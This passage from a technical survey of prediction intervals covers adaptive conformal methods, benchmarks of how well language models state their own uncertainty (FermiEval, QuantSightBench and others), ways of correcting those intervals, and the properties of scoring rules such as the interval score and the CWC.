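With the latest 500 cases, adaptive conformal inference had coverage almost exactly on target, between 94.8% and 95.1% on every stream. Its update rule forces long-run coverage to the target whatever the intervals look like, so their widths are more informative. Its intervals were wider than AdaPI's on 12 of the 16 streams. On a stream recording the output of wave-energy converters, they took up 54% of the range of outcomes on average, against 6% for AdaPI. AdaPI's coverage was weakest on bike rentals, at 93.5%.

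The other methods didn't always achieve their guaranteed coverage either. Conformal PID control, which adjusts q directly, covered only 62% to 74% of outcomes on four streams of 14,000 to 72,000 cases. Its theorem has conditions on the scores and on how strongly the method responds to accumulated misses, and a practical implementation may not meet them.

Sun and colleagues were testing their own method, so their results call for some caution, though their conclusion is moderate. They found that conformal methods are preferable when closeness to the target coverage matters most and AdaPI when width does, and that the ranking changes with the dataset and the choice of calibration window. Some streams needed no adjustment. On a dataset of diamond prices, where the relationship between a stone's measurements and its price is fairly stable, the unadjusted normal intervals gave the best trade-off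 by the study's measure. Sun and colleagues advise checking recent coverage before adding any adaptive step.

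## Asking a language model to state its own interval

Every method so far needs past cases with known outcomes, either to fit a model or to calibrate it, but many questions have very few. For example, someone forecasting this year's shortfall in the world's silver supply has only a handful of earlier years to work from, but a great deal of relevant news. A large language model has learned from a large body of text and can answer such a question without further training, so the user can ask it for a lower and an upper limit. The model then works as an interval predictor whose input is a question in plain words.

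People already ask language models for quantities, and the replies often contain ranges. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it forecast about 4.76 million and gave a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million, which they had not requested.

### Three tests of stated intervals

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark of 1,000 Science Olympiad questions that ask for an order of magnitude. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The paper uses 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. The prompt asks for two whole numbers, L and U, such that the answer lies between 10^L and 10^U with a stated confidence. Because the answers are fixed facts, these ranges are, strictly speaking, credible intervals, but their coverage can be measured in the same way as that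 of prediction intervals.

Epstein and colleagues tested small, cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the correct answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed the coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals covered 63% of answers at a 90% target, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

The misses were also large. At a 99% target, the interval score adds 200 points for each power of ten between the answer and the interval, and the three models averaged 293 points. The answer was therefore about 1.4 powers of ten outside the interval, averaged over all questions. If about 35% of the intervals missed, the average miss was roughly four powers of ten.

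QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark, tested stronger models on real forecasts. Its 1,000 questions were drawn from news articles and resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The training data for all 11 models ended before September 2025. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval.

None of the models reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of less than two points, which is too small to explain the shortfalls, though the order of the leading models is less certain. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

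Coverage improved when the prompt stated the target level. GPT-5.4's intervals covered 75.3% of outcomes when it was prompted for a 90% interval and 68.2% when it was given no level, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar difference. In a separate test at targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, the models widened their intervals as the target rose, but not enough, so coverage fell further below the target.

Coverage also fell as the quantities got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle with scale, but this comparison probably overstates the problem because it groups questions by their true answers. In the quiet group of the two-group example, the ideal interval of ±1.645 contains every outcome between −1 and 1 and none beyond ±2, so even a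 perfect forecaster has low coverage on extreme outcomes. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole decline, though, since most questions make the rough size of the answer clear.

The worst results come from Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They wrote 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness, drawing equally on a personality survey, a US health survey, international health statistics and job-market data. They calculated the answers from the raw data so that a model could not just recall a published figure.

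When eleven models were asked for 95% intervals, the ranges they gave contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus's point estimates were also closer, with a typical error of about 23% of the true value, compared with about 90% for Haiku.

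### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation, the perception tunnel, for why coverage stays flat while the target rises. They suppose that the evidence available to the model implies a full distribution F for the answer, but that each reply uses only a randomly positioned slice of F holding a share β of the probability. The model then gives the correct equal-tailed limits for that slice, as though it were the whole distribution.

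If the slice begins at cumulative probability I, it ends at I + β. The lower limit lies at cumulative probability I + βα/2 and the upper limit at I + β − βα/2. The probability between them is

β × (1 − α)

As the target approaches 100%, coverage approaches β rather than 100%. With β = 0.65, the formula gives coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, close to GPT-4o-mini's 63%, 59% and 64%. The formula also implies a shortfall that grows with the target, as in QuantSightBench. These matches are weak evidence for the formula, because any process that makes a model's intervals depend little on the requested level would also give three similar coverage figures.

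The same researchers also suggest how the slices might arise. A model usually writes out some reasoning before its answer, and each assumption it makes narrows the answers that can follow. For the pennies question, the model might settle on an area for Pennsylvania, and its range would then reflect only the uncertainty in the remaining steps. A second attempt might start from a different area and give a different range. Neither range includes the uncertainty about the area, much as a single model's variance doesn't include its disagreement with other models.

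Models may also be too confident because the answer is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports tests on multiple-choice questions with four options, where a model's confidence in the four should total 100%. The totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the conversation presented the answers as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when the answers seemed to come from the user. Nobody knows whether the same effect makes models state narrower intervals.

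The wording of the request could also affect coverage. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a population percentage, which a statistician might take to mean sampling error alone. If 40% of 5,000 respondents answer yes, that margin is about 1.4 percentage points, far less than the typical error of a model that estimates the figure from memory. This might explain why coverage was so low, but it is only a guess. Hobor and colleagues note that other prompts might give different results.

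The tunnel hypothesis also assumes that F is right, and for some subjects it clearly isn't. On the US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. The models did well on rare conditions and much worse on common ones, which suggests that they give low numbers by default when they lack information.

Asking for a whole distribution does not solve the problem either. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to choose a distribution and its parameters for 178 statistics about health, jobs and company finance. The central estimates were about as accurate as estimates from five randomly chosen cases. For health and jobs, over 80% of the true values were within two standard deviations of the best models' estimates, whereas a normal distribution has 95% of its probability in that range. For company finance, the best models needed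 three standard deviations to cover over 80% of the true values.

### More reasoning and more information

Many recent models let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko varied this setting for four models, which received background information with each question but could not search. The table gives the coverage of the models' 90% intervals.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
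|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Only Opus gained much, and it was still 17 points short. When Hobor and colleagues pooled their models, they found that more effort widened the intervals but made no significant difference to coverage or accuracy. Renda and colleagues got much the same result when they varied reasoning effort, sampling temperature and prompts. This is roughly what the tunnel account would predict, because a longer chain of reasoning still follows one set of assumptions.

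The evidence is mixed on whether searching for information helps. Access to the news archive improved coverage in QuantSightBench, mostly for weaker models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, with 25 questions from each dataset, web search made the estimates worse overall. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 improved, though not significantly. The results may differ because of the kind of question. News articles contain information directly relevant to a forecast, but a statistic that Hobor and colleagues had just calculated is unlikely to be on any web page, so a search may return a similar figure for a different group.

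### Whether the widths follow the difficulty

Intervals that are too narrow can still be useful if they are wider for harder questions, because a single correction could then fix all of them. Qin and Andriushchenko report that every model they tested gave wider intervals for harder questions. They measured each interval's width and the distance from its midpoint to the true answer, both as fractions of that answer, and found that the two rose together.

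The measure makes that result look stronger than it is, because both the width and the error are divided by the correct answer. Suppose a model gave the interval 50 to 150 for every question. When the answer is 100, the relative width is 1 and the relative error is 0. When the answer is 10, they are 10 and 9. The two rise together even though the interval never changes. The relationship might still hold under a better measure, but this one can't establish it.

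Renda and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's stated uncertainty and its error, which avoids the shared denominator. Stated uncertainty predicted accuracy well on the health statistics, but not reliably on jobs or company finance. The correlations differed more between subjects than between models. A user therefore can't assume that a wide interval means the question is hard without checking on similar questions.

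### Correcting the intervals

The simplest remedy is to apply conformalized quantile regression to the model's stated lower and upper limits, as with any other interval predictor. Epstein and colleagues did this with their 500 calibration questions and got close to the target coverage at every level. The average interval score improved by 25% at a 90% target, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

That version adds the same number of powers of ten to every interval. Hobor and colleagues scaled each interval by its own width, which keeps whatever information the widths contain. They divided each calibration error by the full width of the stated interval, took the conformal quantile q of the results, and returned the model's estimate plus or minus q times the width. Coverage rose close to 95% for most groups, and q was typically between 2 and 5. By their formula, the new interval extends q full widths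 on each side of the estimate, so it is typically four to ten times as wide as the original, although they describe the widening as two to five times.

They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each model and subject, but a finite 95% interval requires at least 19.

A deeper problem is that calibration needs answered questions similar to the new one, and the lack of such questions was a large part of the reason for asking a language model. Calibrating on Olympiad puzzles provides no guarantee for silver forecasts. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* shows how calibration can fail in a related task, where language models propose equations to fit data. Standard conformal intervals reached their target coverage within the range of the observed inputs but often fell short outside it. Coverage outside that range improved when the intervals were widened wherever rival equations disagreed.

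Disagreement between a model's replies might serve the same purpose, and the tunnel hypothesis leads to an exact recipe that needs no calibration questions. The user asks the same question many times, then takes the 5% quantile of the lower limits and the 95% quantile of the upper limits. Suppose β = 0.65 and the target is 90%. The lower limits are then spread evenly between cumulative probabilities of 3.25% and 38.25%. Their 5% quantile is at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5%, which is where the lower limit of the full distribution belongs. The result is the same for any β. Epstein and colleagues prove this but report no experiments with the recipe, and it can't help if F is wrong.

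### Reading the distribution from inside the model

Another approach uses the probabilities a language model computes as it writes, instead of asking it for limits. The model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. When the answer is a number, these probabilities form a predictive distribution.

Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to answer with only a whole number, and rescaled the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens to sum to 1. They then collected numbers, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the target. Coverage was 85% at a 90% target, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%, much better than for the stated intervals. The interval score improved by 5% at the 95% target and by 20% at 99%, but got worse at 90%. Conformal correction scored better at all three targets. The other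 two companies' interfaces did not return enough token probabilities for this method.

Finding a quantile takes more steps when the numbers have several digits. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) describes an exact way to find quantiles when a model writes numbers digit by digit in a fixed format. Suppose answers have three digits, and the model gives a probability of 2% to a first digit of 0 and 10% to a first digit of 1. The 5% quantile must then begin with 1, because 2% of the probability lies below 100 and 12% lies below 200. The method next finds the second digit at which the cumulative probability reaches 5%, then finds the third digit in the same way. An equal-tailed interval takes two such searches, one for each endpoint.

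Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, describe a way to estimate the distribution of a model's numerical outputs without having it write any digits. They gave the open model Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue, recorded its internal activations before it wrote anything, and drew 100 continuations of each series. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict seven quantiles of those continuations from the activations. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude, and another, trained on the pinball loss, predicts the value within it.

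On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals covered between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's continuations. On real series, coverage was 88.5% when the probe had trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% on datasets it hadn't seen, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial data. The main benefit is speed. After a single pass through the model, a related probe that predicted the mean was about as accurate at forecasting the next value as the average of 20 to 25 continuations.

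However, these coverage figures don't measure how often the intervals contain the true value. The probe learns where the model's own answers fall, so if those answers are too close together, the probe's intervals will be too narrow. The probe also requires the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide. With an accurate probe, researchers could still tell whether overconfidence begins in the model's distribution or only when the model states the two limits of an interval.

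### Newer models

The models in these tests are no longer current, and nobody appears to have published results on such questions for models released since mid-2026. Coverage in QuantSightBench improved from one generation of models to the next, so the newest models may well do better than 79%.

The closest evidence comes from Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*. They gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, artificial datasets with known causes and asked for 95% intervals for causal effects. The models could write and run code, so they computed their intervals from data and did not have to rely on memory. These are confidence intervals for an effect, which makes the comparison with forecasting loose. (In one task that asked for a 90% prediction interval from clean data, 11 of the 12 models passed on all three attempts.)

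Only 39% of the 2,231 intervals contained the true effect, and 46% of GPT-6 Astra's did. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too short. The typical interval in this group would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide. Coverage was 79% when the models could observe the variables directly and 29% when they had only very noisy measurements of some of them. The intervals widened as the noise grew, but not nearly enough.

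Judging by the code, the likely reason is that the models left out the error from reconstructing the badly measured variables. In 95% of the failed analyses, the model used a standard formula or resampled the data. As models usually apply them, these methods capture the error from a limited sample but not the reconstruction error. Models that can run code may therefore overlook uncertainty about their own analysis, as human modellers often do.

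In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate the probability that it would resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and then attempt them. Its estimates were far too high, but a conjecture it resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time.

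## How intervals are scored, and whether a score can reward the shortest one

Most papers report the share of test outcomes that fall inside their intervals and the intervals' average width. These two numbers don't settle which method is better, partly because researchers want different intervals. Those who derive intervals from an estimated distribution usually aim for the equal-tailed one, while those who learn the limits directly usually aim for the shortest. A measure that favours one can penalise the other.

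### Measured coverage is only an estimate

Measured coverage, the fraction of test outcomes that fall inside their intervals, has a standard error of √(C(1 − C)/N) if the N test cases are independent and the true coverage is C. At a true coverage of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 test cases, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.3 with 10,000. A measured coverage of 87% is therefore unremarkable with 100 cases, but with 1,000 it is more than three standard errors below the target.

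Schweizer and colleagues allow for this noise by accepting a method as valid if its measured coverage is at most 1.645 standard errors below the 90% target, which means at least 85.1% with 100 cases and 88.4% with 1,000. This keeps them from rejecting many good methods by chance, since a method with a true coverage of exactly 90% fails only about one time in twenty. The safety margin of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, is meant to avoid accepting a bad method that got lucky, and would require a single candidate to cover about 91% of 1,000 cases. With 1,000 cases, a method whose measured coverage is between 88.4% and about 91% would therefore pass the first rule and fail the second.

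For calibrated methods, the random draw of the calibration set, described earlier, adds to this noise. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret, 2026) gives the exact distribution of measured coverage for finite calibration and test sets. With 1,000 cases in each, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1.3 points. With only 100 calibration cases it is about 3.1 points, and a larger test set would barely reduce it. The paper studies polynomials that stand in for slow computer simulations, where data are scarce, so it repeats an experiment 100 times with new training data and shows the whole spread of coverage.

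The standard error formula also assumes independent test cases, which is often false. *Fabric retrofit scenario analysis under uncertainty for an urban housing stock* uses 15,512 test dwellings, but they belong to only 5,989 groups of buildings, and flats in one building probably have similar errors. If all the dwellings were independent, the standard error at 90% coverage would be 0.24 points. If the intervals in each group either all covered the true value or all missed it, the standard error would be at least 0.39 points. The study resamples whole building groups to measure the uncertainty of its point errors, and the same technique would work for coverage.

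### Why width alone cannot rank two methods

Suppose outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters both know this. One reports intervals of ±1.645, which cover 90% of outcomes and are 3.29 wide. The other reports intervals of ±1.555, which cover 88% and are 3.11 wide. Both forecasters have the same information, so the second one's intervals are 5.5% narrower only because they cover fewer outcomes.

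For normal outcomes, raising coverage by one percentage point requires intervals about 3% wider near a 90% target and about 4.4% wider near a 95% target. A 5% reduction in width therefore means little if coverage also falls by two points, and with 100 test cases a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Width comparisons only make sense at equal coverage. One way to equalize coverage is to scale each method's intervals by a factor chosen on held-out data before comparing widths on the test set.

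Many papers also divide the average width by the range of the outcomes to compare datasets measured in different units. This distorts the comparison, because the range grows with the number of cases. For normal outcomes, the largest and smallest of 100 cases are typically 5.0 standard deviations apart, and those of 10,000 cases are 7.7 apart, so the same intervals would look 35% narrower on the larger test set. Dividing by the standard deviation of the outcomes avoids this.

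### The interval score is two pinball losses

The interval score can be split into the two pinball losses that train the lower and upper quantiles, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, which helps show which interval it favours.

If the outcome y is inside the interval, the loss for the lower limit is (α/2)(y − L) and the loss for the upper limit is (α/2)(U − y). The sum is (α/2)(U − L), and multiplying it by 2/α gives the width. If y is below L, the loss for the lower limit is (1 − α/2)(L − y), and the loss for the upper limit is still (α/2)(U − y). These add up to

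(α/2)(U − L) + (L − y)

Multiplying the sum of the two losses by 2/α gives the interval score, which is the width plus 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearer endpoint. The same holds when the outcome is above U. In the earlier example, with the interval [2, 5], an outcome of 7 and a 90% target, the two losses are 0.25 and 1.9, and 20 × (0.25 + 1.9) is 43, as before.

A score is consistent for a quantity if forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting what they believe that quantity to be, and strictly consistent if no other report does as well. Each pinball loss is strictly consistent for its own quantile, so the sum of the two is strictly consistent for the pair of quantiles that bound the equal-tailed interval, provided the distribution has a finite mean. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) adds that the same reasoning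 works for any two levels. For example, someone who wants 1% of outcomes below the interval and 9% above it can add the pinball losses at 1% and 91%.

Other strictly consistent scores exist for the equal-tailed interval. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, up to rescaling, the interval score is the only one that treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount.

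The interval score is noisy too. For normal outcomes and correct 90% intervals, it averages 4.13 times the outcome's standard deviation, and the scores of single cases have a standard deviation of 3.44 in the same units, because a few misses carry large penalties. The standard error is 2.6% of the average with 1,000 test cases and 8.3% with 100. Researchers can detect smaller differences between two methods by scoring both on the same cases and averaging the difference, since an extreme outcome usually raises both scores.

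When outcomes are counts, several intervals can have the same expected score. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the target coverage is 80%. The intervals [1, 2], [0, 2], [1, 3] and [0, 3] are all equal-tailed and have an expected score of 3, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. With enough data, a test for coverage of exactly 80% would reject most of these intervals even though they are good forecasts, but comparing average scores remains valid.

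### Taking logarithms

Prices, populations and other positive quantities often span several orders of magnitude, so forecasters tend to score them on a logarithmic scale. This does not change which interval is best, which is the equal-tailed one on either scale. The logarithm keeps values in the same order, so if 5% of outcomes lie below L, then 5% of their logarithms lie below log L. The limits of the equal-tailed interval for log Y are therefore the logarithms of the limits for Y.

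Scores on the dollar and log scales both rank a perfect forecaster first, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently because they penalize misses differently. If a lower limit is $10,000 above the actual price, the dollar-scale penalty is the same for a $50,000 flat as for a $5 million house, while the log-scale penalty is about 91 times as large for the flat. The scale should therefore reflect which errors matter to the user.

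The shortest interval does not carry over in this way, because which interval is shortest depends on the scale. Suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, like the waiting times used earlier. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30. On the log scale, that interval is infinitely wide, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The interval that is shortest on the log scale runs from 0.08 to 3.93 in the original units, which makes it 67% wider in those units than the interval from 0 to 2.30.

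### Which intervals a score can reward

A quantity is elicitable if some score is strictly consistent for it. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as one such score, and so is every quantile, but the variance is not. If a quantity is not elicitable, no score will always put the forecaster who reports it correctly ahead of those who don't, and nobody can train a model to produce it just by minimising an average loss over cases.

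In 2018, Askanazi and colleagues described what a score for the shortest interval should look like but left open whether one exists. Brehmer and Gneiting later answered the question for all three kinds of interval. The equal-tailed interval is elicitable using pinball losses. The modal interval, which has a fixed width, is also elicitable, and essentially the only score that works records whether the outcome fell inside the interval.

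The shortest interval is not elicitable for wide classes of distributions. The theorem applies to any class that contains a distribution with an empty gap beside its shortest interval, all shifted and stretched versions of that distribution, and all mixtures of those. For coverage targets above 50%, such a distribution is easy to build from any distribution with bounded support. A similar result holds for counts.

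The shortest and modal intervals are closely related, so it is surprising that a score can reward the modal interval but not, in general, the shortest one. If the shortest 90% interval is 2.30 wide, it is also the modal interval of that width, and counting hits would reward it. But the forecaster would need to know the width in advance, and it depends on the distribution the forecast is supposed to describe. Brehmer and Gneiting don't know whether the connection could yield a score for the shortest interval in some narrower class of distributions.

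Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019), in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, independently reached the same negative result. They also found that a score can reward a forecaster for reporting the full set of intervals that reach the target coverage, instead of picking one. But this requires giving, for every possible lower limit, the smallest upper limit that reaches that coverage, which is nearly as demanding as reporting the whole distribution.

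### The argument from mixtures

The proof rests on a simple fact about averages. Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate it with two distributions, shown here for a 90% target:

- F₀ spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5.
- F₁ spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5.

The shortest 90% interval is [0, 1] under F₀ and [0, 2] under F₁. Suppose the outcome comes from F₁ with probability λ and from F₀ otherwise. For any λ above zero, however small, [0, 1] holds less than 90% of the probability, and the shortest 90% interval is [0, 2].

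Suppose some score did reward the shortest interval, and let D be the expected score of [0, 1] minus the expected score of [0, 2]. Because lower scores are better, D must be negative under F₀ and positive under F₁. Say that it is −1 and 3. The expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under its parts, so

D = (1 − λ) × (−1) + λ × 3

At λ = 0.1, D is −0.6, so [0, 1] gets the better score. But [0, 1] covers only 85.5% of the mixture's outcomes, and the correct interval is [0, 2]. No such score exists, because other values in place of −1 and 3 would give the same problem at some other λ. A weighted average that is negative at λ = 0 stays negative over some range of λ above 0.

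The pinball loss avoids this problem. Under F₀, no outcomes fall between 1 and 2, so every number in that gap is a 90% quantile, and 1 and 2 have the same expected pinball loss. D is therefore zero at λ = 0 instead of negative, and 2 correctly scores better for any λ above zero.

These distributions look contrived, with their flat steps and empty gaps, and the general theorem also requires gaps. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a score exists when every distribution has some probability everywhere, as mixtures of normal distributions do. This limitation matters because many forecasting models output such mixtures, though nobody seems to have found a score that works for them.

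The theorem matters when the forecaster and the person scoring are uncertain about the distribution's shape. If both know that the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest and equal-tailed intervals coincide, and the interval score rewards both. If they know that the density is highest at 0 and falls steadily from there, as it does for the waiting times, the shortest interval runs from 0 to the 90% quantile, and the pinball loss for that quantile is enough to score it.

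### What the interval score does to the shortest interval

The exponential distribution with mean 1 illustrates the size of the effect. The probability that an outcome exceeds y is e^(−y), so the 5% quantile is −ln 0.95 = 0.05 and the 95% quantile is −ln 0.05 = 3.00. The equal-tailed 90% interval is therefore [0.05, 3.00], which is about 2.94 wide. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to ln 10 = 2.30 and is 22% narrower.

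Outcomes above an upper limit U exceed it by 1 on average, whatever U is. For the equal-tailed interval, 5% of outcomes are above U, so their expected penalty is 20 × 0.05 = 1.00, and outcomes below the lower limit of 0.05 add 0.03. For the shortest interval, 10% are above U, so the expected penalty is 2.00. The last row of the table shows a forecaster who believes the mean is 0.77 and reports equal-tailed intervals based on that mean.

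| Reported interval | Coverage | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed, correct mean: [0.05, 3.00] | 90% | 2.94 | 3.97 |
| Shortest, correct mean: [0, 2.30] | 90% | 2.30 | 4.30 |
| Equal-tailed, mean 23% too low: [0.04, 2.31] | 86% | 2.27 | 4.27 |

A forecaster who knows the distribution exactly and reports the shortest interval scores 8% worse than one who reports the equal-tailed interval. The same forecaster also scores slightly worse than one whose estimate of the mean is 23% too low and whose intervals cover only 86% of outcomes. The interval score is therefore a poor way to evaluate a method designed to find the shortest interval, at least when outcomes are skewed.

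The score is still reasonable, because its penalty grows with how far the outcome falls outside the interval. This suits a traveller for whom waiting ten minutes beyond the limit is ten times as bad as waiting one. People who mind every miss equally have more reason to want the shortest interval.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Engineers often use a different combined measure, the coverage width-based criterion, or CWC. It comes from the same group as the LUBE method. If C is the measured coverage and W the average width, usually divided by the range of outcomes, then the criterion equals

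- W, if C is at or above the target;
- W × (1 + e^(η × (target − C))), if C is below the target.

The constant η is often 50. The criterion is still in use. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) makes it the primary measure of quality, and Barry-Straume and colleagues used it in 2026, along with coverage and width, to compare five methods for predicting turbine temperatures. One of the five, LUBE, is usually trained with a loss closely related to the criterion, so the comparison may favour LUBE.

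The score jumps when coverage falls below the target. With η = 50, the width is multiplied by 1 at 90.0% coverage and by 2.05 at 89.9%. Suppose method A covers 89.9% of outcomes with a width of 10, and method B covers 90.1% with a width of 20. A scores 20.5 and B scores 20, so B gets the better score even though its intervals are twice as wide and cover only 0.2 points more. Because of sampling noise, a method with a true coverage of exactly 90% falls below the target on nearly half of all test sets of 1,000 cases. If it is one standard error short, its score is 2.6 times what it would have been at 90%. With 100 test cases, it is 5.5 times.

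*Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a study of wind power forecasts, describes misrankings of this kind. It also points out that the criterion, like the LUBE loss, is zero when every interval has zero width, and proposes a modified formula with a small added constant to prevent this.

The best-known objection comes from Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*. They argued that a score must give its best value to perfect forecasts, or forecasters can improve their scores with tricks instead of better forecasts. In their example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², which is high at both ends and zero in the middle. The correct equal-tailed 90% interval is [0.017, 0.983]. The trick is to return the full range, [0, 1], for a random 90% of cases and the single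 point 0.5 for the rest. The first section described the same trick for the whole number line. The table also includes the shortest interval and the interval score for comparison.

| Intervals | Coverage | CWC | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed, [0.017, 0.983] | 90% | 0.966 | 0.98 |
| Shortest, [0, 0.964] | 90% | 0.964 | 1.00 |
| Full range or a single point, at random | 90% | 0.900 | 1.65 |

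All three have exactly 90% coverage, so the criterion equals the average width, and the random intervals do best on it. They are far worse by the interval score, because a single point at 0.5 misses by 0.375 on average and the score penalizes each miss heavily.

This example depends on outcomes that cluster at both ends. If the density has a single peak, each extra point of coverage adds more width than the one before, so mixing wide intervals with empty ones at random cannot reduce the average width. The example would therefore not work for normal errors, but it is relevant to the forecasts Pinson and Tastu were discussing, because wind farms often produce almost nothing or close to full capacity. The zero-width problem, by contrast, applies to any continuous distribution.

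Abbas Khosravi and Saeid Nahavandi, who helped develop the criterion, replied in the same journal. Their *Closure to the Discussion* (2014) analysed how the criterion had affected their published wind power intervals and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate intervals.

The criterion has more recent support from Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*. They compared 13 measures on 26 datasets and found that the measures often contradicted each other, sometimes about the same model before and after correction. They named the criterion one of the two most dependable measures. The other compares predicted standard deviations with actual errors, so it can't be applied to intervals alone.

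These findings can both be right because they concern different uses. Wibbeke and colleagues assume that good measures should rank datasets in a similar order, so their comparison gives some evidence of how a measure behaves on the intervals that ordinary models produce. Pinson and Tastu ask what happens when someone tries to get the lowest value. That matters most when people also use the criterion to tune or train a model, as they often do, because an optimiser will search for these loopholes. A paper that needs only a single number for a table can use the interval score, which doesn't have them.

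Schweizer and colleagues call the criterion hard to interpret, and wanted a measure that penalizes low coverage more heavily than the interval score does. Their score multiplies the penalty for misses by a factor that grows once coverage falls below their acceptance threshold. With 1,000 test cases and 85% coverage at a 90% target, the factor is about 1.6. This seems a safer way to penalize low coverage, because the modified score is never below the ordinary interval score and equals it when coverage is acceptable. In a large test set, the correct equal-tailed interval therefore still gets the lowest score.

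### The reply from those who minimise width

People who minimise width can accept the theorem and still say that it doesn't affect them, because they want the smallest average width at a given coverage. This constrained problem calls for two measurements, coverage and width. Calibration on held-out data sets the coverage, leaving only width to compare.

A simple loss helps show why this works where a single score fails. Suppose an interval's loss is its width plus a fixed penalty of λ if it misses the outcome. Widening one end by a tiny amount d adds d to the width and reduces the expected penalty by λ × d × (the density of outcomes at that end). The expected loss is therefore lowest when the density at each end is 1/λ (or when the interval has reached the edge of the possible outcomes). For the exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a penalty of 10 gives [0, 2.30], the shortest 90% interval.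 But if the mean is 2, the same penalty gives [0, 3.22], which covers only 80%, while the shortest 90% interval is [0, 4.61]. No single penalty gives the shortest 90% interval for every distribution, as one would expect from the theorem.

A modeller with data can adjust the fee, though, until the intervals cover 90% of cases overall. In the two-group example, a fee of about 20 achieves this and gives the same narrowest intervals as in the section on direct learning. For the smallest average width, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a conformal score based on the estimated density. Calibration then sets one density cutoff for all cases, which plays the same role as 1/λ.

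The reply seems right for modellers who tune their own model on their own data and can check its coverage. But minimising length has the drawback seen in the two-group example, where the narrowest intervals cover too many of the quiet cases and too few of the noisy ones. *Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2024) gives the same warning. The interval score penalises this unevenness because its expected value is lowest when each case's interval runs between that case's own quantiles. In the example, the expected score is 8.58 for the narrowest intervals and 8.25 for the wider ones that cover 90% of each group.

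The reply is less convincing when one party asks another for forecasts. Contest entrants can't see the test outcomes, so they can't be sure their intervals will cover 90% of them. Disqualifying an entry that covers 89.5% brings back the jump in the CWC, but accepting it encourages everyone to aim slightly low. Brehmer and Gneiting see no obvious way to give forecasters a reason to report their true shortest intervals, so they prefer the equal-tailed interval and support the interval score, which contests such as M4 have used.

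### What a sound report contains

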